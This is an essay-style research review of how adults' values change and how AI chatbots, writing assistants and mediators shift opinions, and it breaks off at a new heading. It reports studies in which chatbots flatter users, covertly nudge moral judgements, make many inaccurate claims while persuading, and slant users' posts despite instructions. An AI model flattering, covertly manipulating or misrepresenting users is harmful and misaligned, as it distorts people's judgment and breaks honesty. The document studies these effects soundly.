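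In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue that the two camps in the debate about change in adults mostly agree about the facts, but one asks whether people change at all and the other asks how much. Across 609 measures from seven surveys, they found that adults commonly change, but that these changes explain little of the differences between them. College graduates changed less than other Americans, which would be surprising if education mainly made people open to new information.

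This evidence favours models with anchors over pure averaging, but panels that don't record who talks to whom can't show why a person returns to her usual answer. Something inside her may be fixed, or her friends, job and newspaper may be the same as they were two years ago. In the second case, she could be entirely open to influence and have settled at a point between the influences around her. The two explanations have very different implications for how she would respond if her surroundings changed.

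Panels also can't easily show which kind of influence is at work. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, ran a million simulations of how Americans might have changed their minds about legalising marijuana and kept the 911 that best matched the survey. Most of these fitted the data about equally well, though in some many people moved slightly, as in averaging, and in others a few people moved a long way, as in the voter model. Even on data the researchers generated themselves, with a known amount of change, their method correctly identified only 36% to 61% of the people who had changed, depending on the issue.

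### Young adults and ageing

People seem most open to lasting change when they are young. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, people under 30 showed evidence of lasting change in their general political outlook and in whether they thought most people could be trusted, but older people did not. However, age differences were clear on only 22 measures, and on eight of those older people showed more lasting change. For example, they were more likely to change their views on whether ageing parents should live with their children, perhaps because the question had become practical for them.

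Most of these measures are of opinions or habits, but *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* tracked personal values, such as security, achievement and benevolence, for 12 years in the Netherlands. Most of these values changed in the youngest generation. Change continued past 30 and became negligible at older ages. Every generation came to care more about security and the welfare of people in general, and less about excitement, so events during those years probably affected everyone.

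*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on research which found that personal values shift in predictable ways over a lifetime. If each generation starts with the same values and changes in the same way as it ages, individuals' values change but the population's stay the same, as long as the mix of ages does too. A population's values can also change while each individual's stay the same.

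### How a population changes when its members don't

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. If adult life lasts about 60 years, half the adult population turns over in three decades. Much of the decline could therefore have happened without anyone being persuaded, as older people died and were replaced by younger people who had grown up with different views.

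The simplest way to add replacement to the earlier models is to suppose that adults never change their minds and that each year the oldest sixtieth die and newcomers replace them. If all the adults start at 0.3 and all newcomers arrive at 0.7, the average reaches 0.5 after 30 years and 0.7 after 60. A pollster at year 30 would find two equal camps whose members never change their minds, and might conclude that the society had polarized permanently, even though it would reach consensus 30 years later.

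Replacement can also keep values moving indefinitely. Suppose each newcomer starts 0.1 above the average adult of the day, perhaps because she grew up richer or safer. The average then rises by about a third of the scale per century until it reaches the top, even though no individual changes. At any moment, the youngest adults are only about 0.2 ahead of the oldest. A panel study of this society would correctly find that each person's values were stable, but that finding wouldn't show where the society was heading.

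Whether disagreement between groups lasts depends on how newcomers get their starting views. If children inherit only their own camp's view, the camps last for ever. If each child weights her own camp's view at 0.9 and the other's at 0.1, the gap shrinks by a fifth per generation and halves in about three. In a real population, then, the starting views that anchor each generation come largely from upbringing. Values would stay the same only if newcomers had the same spread of views as the people they replaced.

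The share of social change that comes from replacement varies by issue. Edelmann and colleagues cite earlier work finding that replacement plays a somewhat larger role than changes that affect all ages at once. Kiley and Vaisey say many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, but they attribute the shift on marijuana mainly to replacement. I doubt the marijuana claim because support for legalisation rose too fast. According to Keskintürk and colleagues, it went from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. If adult life lasts 60 years, a decade replaces about a sixth of adults. Even if everyone who died had opposed legalisation and every new adult had supported it, support would have reached only 52%. Some living people must have changed their minds, and Vaisey and Kiley did later find signs of lasting change on this question in at least one panel.

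Replacement therefore limits how fast values can change without adults being persuaded, and it makes such change hard to notice. If something shifted every newcomer's starting view by 0.1 but had no effect on existing adults, the population's average would move by less than 0.02 in the first ten years, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in most surveys. After 60 years, the average would have moved by the full 0.1 without any adult having changed their mind.

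## Experiments on chatbots that persuade, advise or flatter

An experiment can detect shifts that a survey would miss, because the researchers decide who talks to the AI and can compare them with people who don't. Most experiments with chatbots measure political opinions. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring values, because it tested whether a chatbot could change people's judgements of right and wrong.

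### A chatbot that discussed right and wrong

Teng and colleagues recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each scene was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scene again.

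For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to shift the participant's rating without saying so. If the first rating was above 5, it brought up excuses, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it brought up foreseeable harm or better options that the wrongdoer had ignored. If the rating was 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenes, the chatbot and the participant discussed something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated all the scenes again.

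| Average rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed to be stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed to be more lenient (the same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Not pushed (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Pushed to be more lenient (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Not pushed (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Only 26 of the people who came back had rated any scene low enough for the chatbot to push the rating up. Ratings moved in the intended direction whether the chatbot pushed them up or down, and they showed no sign of returning to their original levels. Teng and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days.

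### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

The sample is small, and the chatbot nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Ratings tend to move that way anyway, through regression to the mean. Someone who usually rates a scene 7 may happen to give it an 8 one day, and her next rating will probably be nearer 7. If a chatbot has argued for leniency in between, her return to her usual rating looks like persuasion.

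Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the scenes the chatbot didn't discuss into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Over the five minutes of conversation, ratings didn't change measurably in either group, but they did change for the scenes the chatbot discussed. This is good evidence of an immediate effect, although the result for leniency was only just statistically significant.

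The reply gives much weaker evidence that the effect lasted. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the scenes the chatbot had pushed down stayed about the same, which Teng and colleagues take as proof that the persuasion persisted. But ratings of the high-rated scenes it hadn't discussed fell during that time, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Suppose the chatbot lowers one rating from 7.5 to 7, and a similar rating that it leaves alone falls from 7.5 to 7 over the two weeks. The first rating has kept all of its change, but it is no lower than it would have been without the chatbot.

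Their overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. For the scenes the chatbot discussed, any move in the direction it pushed counts as positive. For the other scenes, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so regression towards the middle largely cancels out. The index would therefore show some persuasion even if the chatbot had no effect. Having the chatbot push half of the high ratings up and half of the low ones down would have avoided the problem.

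The comparison also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about a scene for five minutes, because the control conversations were about topics such as pets. And it isn't clear that anyone's values changed. A student who starts to consider the pressure on a manager may judge him more leniently by the same standard of fairness as before. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved didn't consistently shift in the direction the chatbot argued for.

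### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments on political opinion have control groups that deal with regression properly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with policy statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

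Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes the shift larger:

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Picking each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open-source models) | 2.3 |
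| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal information added little, despite widespread fears that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter. The number of checkable claims the chatbot made mattered most, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Strategies that appeal more directly to values did badly. Moral reframing, which recasts a policy in terms of the listener's own moral concerns, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

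This suggests the chatbots mostly changed what people believed about the consequences of policies. Someone can change her opinion in this way and keep her values, just as the two people who disagreed about euthanasia did so only because they expected different effects. The 9.4 points are therefore probably a poor guide to how far a chatbot could move someone on a question where no facts are in dispute.

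Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of those were inaccurate. That combination moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had started out disagreeing. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many. They still matter for the test of endorsement, because a person who learned that nearly a third of the claims she had heard were inaccurate might well disown the change in her views.

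### Voters and champion debaters

People's minds are harder to change in elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports the results for more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shift towards Harris was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

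In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots shifted opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots were again much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings.

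Most of these chatbots ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts, at least in writing.

### Persuasion as an unmoving source

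A chatbot that argues for the same position with everybody acts like the newspaper in the earlier examples, whose position never changes. The experiments give a rough idea of the chatbot's weight. In the average condition of the British study, people who started out disagreeing with the chatbot's position moved 15.2 points toward it. If such a person began at 25 and the chatbot's position counts as 100, she moved a fifth of the way, so a single conversation had a weight of about 0.2, compared with 0.01 per round for the newspaper. But people hear from their friends every day, and few will choose to debate a chatbot that often.

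People who disagreed moved further than the average participant. This fits an averaging model, in which people move more when they start further from the chatbot's position. It doesn't fit a strict confidence bound, under which people that far away would ignore the chatbot. The American result doesn't fit a strict bound either, because supporters of each candidate moved towards the other one. These results also show no sign that opposing arguments generally push people's views further away. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and people who close the chat window never hear the argument.

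Chatbots that support opposing candidates could reduce polarization. If every likely Trump voter talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and every likely Harris voter to the pro-Trump one, the two groups would end up 5.4 points closer together. There would be no reason to expect convergence if each group talked only to the chatbot on its own side. The effect on a population therefore depends on who talks to which chatbot, which the researchers decided in these experiments.

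### How much of the effect lasts

One month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the British study still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift. A summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports that roughly a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

These results fall between pure averaging, where such a push never fades, and fixed anchors, where it fades completely. A single follow-up can't show whether the part that remained after a month was permanent or still fading to zero. The difference matters a lot if people have such conversations regularly.

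Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every month, and each conversation moves her views 10 points in the same direction. If 60% of her remaining shift disappears each month, the total levels off at about 17 points just after each conversation, no matter how long this continues. If instead 60% of each shift disappears within a month and the other 40% lasts, each conversation adds 4 points permanently, and ten add 40. The two cases look the same one month after the first conversation, when 40% of the shift remains. Later conversations may also have less effect than the first, particularly if the chatbot repeats itself.

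In panel surveys, most people returned to their usual answers, which makes the levelling-off version more plausible. But those surveys took place before anyone could discuss politics with a chatbot every day.

### What flattery does to opinions

A sycophantic chatbot has no position of its own. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether films are getting longer or it's just her. She will probably get an encouraging answer, as she would have if she had asked whether films were getting shorter.

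In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people to test how sycophantic chatbots affect political attitudes. The topics included gun control and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made people more certain of them, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The shift came mainly from one-sided facts, and validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

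Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

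In one of the three experiments on people, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than those given a non-sycophantic one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, and the effects were larger. It made no difference whether the chatbot sounded warm or mechanical, or whether participants thought a human had written the reply.

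In the imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the community that the participant was in the wrong. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of praise with the effect of criticism, so it doesn't measure the effect of flattery alone.

### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) separated the two by adding a neutral chatbot that neither agreed nor disagreed. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, mostly unwise things they had done or were considering.

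People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not measurably more certain than those who used the neutral one. Their certainty didn't build up over the three weeks, and they showed no loss of intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Part of the apparent effect of flattery may therefore come from the absence of criticism, which would still matter to anyone who replaced a candid friend with a flattering chatbot.

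The clearest effects were on how people saw their relationships. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.5 against 5.7 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. In another of the experiments, people who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss the matter further and expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand them.

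### Flattery in the models

The models could represent flattery in several ways, which lead to different endpoints. If an assistant repeats its user's current opinion, listening to it has the same effect as the user giving more weight to her own opinion. If Ana, Ben and Cara each give such an assistant half of their attention, they still end up agreeing on 0.45, but their disagreement takes sixteen rounds instead of seven to shrink to 1% of its original size. If only Ana has an assistant, she becomes harder to persuade and so gains influence over the final agreement.

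An assistant that remembers its user's earlier views and keeps agreeing with them pulls the user back toward those views, so it can keep people's views apart permanently.

Rathje and colleagues found that people became more extreme, which neither kind of echo can explain. Explaining it requires a model in which agreement counts as new evidence, such as the biased assimilation model. With a bias of 1 in that model, a person at 0.7 who hears her own view repeated moves to 0.84. Flattery of this kind would push two camps apart even if they never heard from each other. One-sided facts might well have this effect, since each one gives the user a new reason for what she already thinks.

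Flattery might also narrow the confidence bound, so that people stop listening to views they would once have considered. Two findings hint at this. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and ones that challenged them as highly biased. In an earlier version of their study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider that person's point of view.

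But one small experiment points the other way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person who disagreed with them. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement with that person in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those whose chatbot had always argued back. Being agreed with seems to have made people more agreeable, though perhaps only in how they spoke. None of these experiments measured a confidence bound directly. That would require showing people views at various distances from their own before and after a period of flattery.

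### Which kind of chatbot people choose

Flattering chatbots have an advantage over persuasive ones in attracting users. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They rated its advice no more useful than people who chose another chatbot did, but they felt that it understood them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

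In the study by Song and colleagues, 59% of people changed their stance after talking to a chatbot that opposed them, compared with 31% after talking to a balanced one. People also trusted the opposing chatbot less. A chatbot that openly argues with its users may therefore persuade few people outside a laboratory, even if it persuades many inside one. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its users, and argues only on the few subjects its owner cares about, could reach far more people, but none of these experiments tested one.

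### When the chatbot gives way

Chatbots can also lose debates with people. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied 266 Americans who took positions on controversial topics. Some debated a chatbot instructed to take the opposite side, while others read a statement against their view and could search the web.

People's answers changed by 0.87 points on a 5-point scale after they debated the standard chatbot, compared with 0.75 points after they just read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's stance changed by 1.19 points. When the chatbot also had personal information about the participant, people changed by 0.93 points and the chatbot by 1.48. On average, the chatbots ended up near neutral, and the distance between person and chatbot roughly halved.

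This doesn't contradict the British results. Jiang and colleagues' groups had only about 80 people each, so the true effect of debating the standard chatbot could be as large as 12% of the scale. They also measured how much people changed regardless of direction, which mixes persuasion with ordinary inconsistency. Their experiment also shows that a chatbot may not hold its position even when told to.

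In the averaging model, whoever moves less has more influence, so within a single conversation a user has more influence than a chatbot that gives way to her. But unless the system stores the conversation, the chatbot returns to its original position for the next user, while the first user keeps any change in her own view. Across a whole population, a chatbot that gives way to everybody can therefore still act like a source that never moves, though a weaker one. This would change if developers trained the next version on those conversations.

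### People who never use the chatbot

None of these experiments measured whether a chatbot's influence passes from its users to other people. Song and colleagues came closest, because their participants later talked with another person, but she was a member of the research team following a script, so her views couldn't change. A private chatbot can affect other people only through what its users say and do, unlike AI that edits messages, which reaches them directly.

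Leaving them out could hide much of the total effect. In the anchored model, raising Ben's starting view by 0.2 raised his final view by 0.12 and Ana's and Cara's by 0.08 each. Researchers who surveyed only Ben would miss more than half of the total change. If they used Ana and Cara as the control group, they would measure a difference of 0.04, a third of the chatbot's true effect on Ben. The experiments avoid this control-group error because they recruit strangers online, who don't influence one another, but they still miss changes in the people whom participants influence.

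Researchers could measure this by giving a chatbot to some members of families, workplaces or villages, leaving other groups without one, and surveying everyone. The study would need to run much longer than three weeks, the longest period of repeated use in these experiments. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years.

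## Experiments and audits of AI that edits or mediates between people

In the model of an AI that edits messages, a small bias grew as it passed through a network. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested whether real language models have such a bias when instructed to keep the writer's meaning.

### What happens when a language model polishes a post

Researchers gave nine models from five families two tasks, turning an argument into a social media post and improving an existing post. LinkedIn offered a button for the second task for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. The texts covered 13 contested topics, and the researchers instructed each model to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

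The models shifted the stance of posts on nearly every topic, and models from different companies mostly shifted it in the same direction. Some posts changed sides, and the table shows the share that did so for Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the audit.

| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
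|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |

One writer sarcastically called cracking summer ice alarming and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The AI's improved version cited new research on thinning ice and ended with a hashtag for climate action. Few people would share a post that contradicted them so plainly, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main analysis. The bias remained among posts whose stance the AI had not reversed.

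Asking a model for its opinion doesn't reliably reveal how it will edit. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and although the models spoke favourably of atheism when asked, they tended to make other people's posts less favourable to it.

These results depend on how the researchers scored stance. For each topic, they built five classifiers that compare a text with the averages of posts labelled "in favour" and posts labelled "against". Each classifier outputs a confidence from 0 to 1 that the text is in favour, and the final score is a weighted average of the five. This method put 82% to 93% of human-written texts on the correct side, depending on the topic. Scoring errors would have to be very lopsided to produce 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

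But the score measures confidence that a post is in favour, which can rise without the post becoming more strongly in favour. One post jokingly asked Hillary Clinton to stop emailing and said she still had the writer's vote. Polishing raised its score from 0.72 to 0.98, though the new version says much the same thing. Greater clarity should move the scores of supporting and opposing posts further apart, so it can't by itself explain why both moved in the same direction.

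Tone might explain some of that. Gemma's edits made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which looks more like a positive tone than a political bias. But tone can't explain all of it, because the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed when the researchers gave Gemma increasingly conservative viewpoints to adopt. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest using human raters, who could help separate tone from political bias.

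### One line in Grok's instructions

X's "Explain this post" button asks the chatbot Grok to give readers context for another person's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the button's instructions, which X has published, on 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. They ran each post five times, and Grok produced three short claims per run, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then judged which side each claim supported, if any.

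For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it. The posts themselves could explain this difference, since the pro-life ones may have happened to make points that were easier to back up.

The researchers therefore removed the instructions' four guidelines one at a time. One was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is online slang for being unapologetic about unfashionable views). Including that line widened the gap in support between pro-life and pro-choice posts by about 20 percentage points, and without it there was no statistically significant slant. Both conditions used the same posts, so this is much better evidence than the first comparison.

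A set of claims can be slanted even if every claim is true. GPT-5.4 was given examples of how to judge, including a research finding that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month, labelled as support for abortion. So the audit partly measures which facts Grok selects. It covers one topic and posts from 2016, and nobody tested whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

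In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) first showed that a writing assistant can shift its user's opinion on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly configured to favor one side.

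People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

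Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which they expected few entrenched views, and they didn't measure opinions beforehand. Later experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, dealt with both problems. One experiment involved 1,097 people who had given their views weeks earlier on the death penalty, voting rights for felons, fracking or genetically modified organisms. The views of those who wrote with a biased assistant shifted towards its side, while the control group's views didn't shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

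In the other experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. The assistant shifted its users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than reading the same arguments in a list did. About 30% of users accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too.

These results cast some doubt on a reassuring feature of the AI-editor model. In that model, the AI edits only messages, so it can't change people's starting views, and the more weight people keep on those views, the smaller the lasting shift. A writing assistant might change the starting views, since the writer's opinion moves along with the text. But the researchers made their assistants far more one-sided than an ordinary product. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so the shifts may not last.

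### What readers think the writer believes

Ordinary assistants with no hidden slant also change how a writer's opinions come across. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they did so only 23% of the time, usually with small changes. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

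Another 10,017 people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved. On 100-point scales, they rated the writers of the AI-assisted versions 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. They also saw less anger in them. These differences in tone are consistent with the cheerful edits in the other audit. The distortions were about half as large when the AI rewrote a full paragraph as when it had only a rating to work from.

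"Distortion" here means a difference from the writer's own paragraph, which may not perfectly reflect what she thinks. Of the writers who preferred the AI's version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better. Still, most disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, and warning them that it would didn't reliably change how much they edited or which version they chose.

Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't clearly help either. The added extremity fell by 55% when the model wrote several versions and a second system picked the one it predicted would distort the stance least. But the share of writers who preferred the AI's paragraph also fell, from 59% to 49%, probably because the chosen versions sounded less confident and less clear. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to fix the problem.

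Röttger and colleagues also found that readers' own opinions moved 1.4 points further towards an AI-assisted paragraph than towards a human one. The difference was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and disappeared for the least distorted.

An AI editor that pushes both sides outwards affects a population differently from one that pulls everybody towards a single view. Suppose two camps hold opinions of 0.3 and 0.7, everyone has an anchoring of 0.3, and the AI makes each message 10% further from the middle than its writer's opinion. If people hear only their own camp, the gap between the camps grows from 0.4 to 0.52. If everyone hears both camps equally, the exaggerations cancel out and the gap shrinks to 0.12, just as it would without AI. Nobody has measured such an exaggeration factor in a real network, but the example shows that the same editor could divide a segregated society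 without harming a mixed one.

### The Habermas Machine

The AI systems described so far edit one person's message at a time. An AI mediator takes in the views of everyone in a group and writes something they might all accept. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach understanding through communication. The experiments had 5,734 participants in the UK, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*.

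*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how an AI mediator helps a small group write a shared statement. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, the mediator drafts revised ones, and the members vote again. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

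Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred them. The simulated election accounted for most of the machine's success. The machine's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more weight than that.

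Groups were also less divided on the question afterwards, so some people had changed their views as well as approving a well-written paragraph. The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the UK population and found that on some topics, separate groups shifted in the same direction.

### Does the agreement follow the mediator's wording?

Groups that never met might shift the same way because one side had better arguments or because the same AI wrote all their statements. The election doesn't rule out the second explanation, because members can choose only among the AI's drafts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are at 0, 0.4 and 1 on an opinion scale, and each prefers statements closer to their own view. If the drafts cover the whole scale, the one at 0.4 beats every other in a two-way vote. If the drafts all lie between 0.5 and 0.7, the one at 0.5 wins, so a fair vote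 still produces a statement to the right of Ben, the middle member.

In the co-writing experiments, people moved towards slanted text that most of them considered balanced, which makes this worry more serious. A single AI that served every group would also lean the same way each time, unlike human mediators, whose leanings vary. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar groups mediators with different known leanings and checking whether the members' private opinions shifted in the same directions.

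Another objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted discussion structured towards consensus. Searching for wording that most people will endorse favours statements that leave out whatever they still disagree about. Pol.is, an older online tool, avoids this by having people vote on many short statements and showing which groups agree on which ones.

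### Later trials and designs

Later evidence is more mixed. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports experiments in which groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charity. In one, average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and people felt about equally well heard either way. That experiment tested live facilitation, so it doesn't contradict the results for written group statements.

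People may also decline to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans in which respondents were less willing to join a discussion facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not seen such a system at work. But if sceptics stay away, the group statement will leave out their views, even if the AI treats participants fairly.

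*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the need for people to keep reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would let far more people be represented, and it might be an acceptable way to make decisions. But a person whose representative does all the listening has no occasion to change her own mind, so the proposal would remove what matters most when the aim is for people to revise their values.

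### Narrowing, moving or hiding disagreement

Suppose two people hold opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 before mediation. Afterward they might hold 0.45 and 0.55, a narrower disagreement. They might hold 0.5 and 0.9, as far apart as before but both moved in the mediator's direction. Or they might sign a joint statement at 0.5 while still privately holding 0.3 and 0.7. Counting signatures can't distinguish the first case from the third, and measuring only the gap would miss the shift in the second. Researchers need to measure each person's private opinion before and after mediation, and preferably again some weeks later.

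How AI editing or mediation affects disagreement depends on the direction of the AI's changes and on whether everyone uses the same system. Changes that explain each side's reasons to the other can narrow a disagreement. If every draft has the same slant, both sides move in that direction. Differences are most likely to stay hidden when the AI's task is to get people to approve a text and nobody asks them afterward what they think.

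Mediation can also help without changing anyone's position. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive political conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which she could accept, change or ignore. Her partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. The pair's own policy positions didn't change. In the terms of the earlier models, such an assistant might widen people's confidence bounds.

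A joint statement about values can be good even if it leaves deeper differences in place. Two people may agree on a rule about abortion clinics although one cares most about the fetus and the other about the woman, and societies depend on such compromises. The statement becomes a problem if somebody later treats it as a record of what both people value, for instance by training an AI on it. That AI would learn a shared value that neither person holds, in words that another AI chose.

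## Simulated societies of language models

Keeping a network of people arguing for dozens of rounds is hard, so some researchers simulate the people with language models. Each copy of a model, called an agent, gets a prompt that assigns it an opinion and often a role, such as nurse or shop owner. In every round, each agent reads its neighbours' messages and writes a new one. Another model usually then scores the opinion in each message.

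In a mathematical model, researchers write down the rule by which an agent changes its opinion. When the agents are language models, researchers have to infer the rule from the agents' discussions, and it may have more to do with the language model than with the network or with how people behave.

### Agreement on the model's own view

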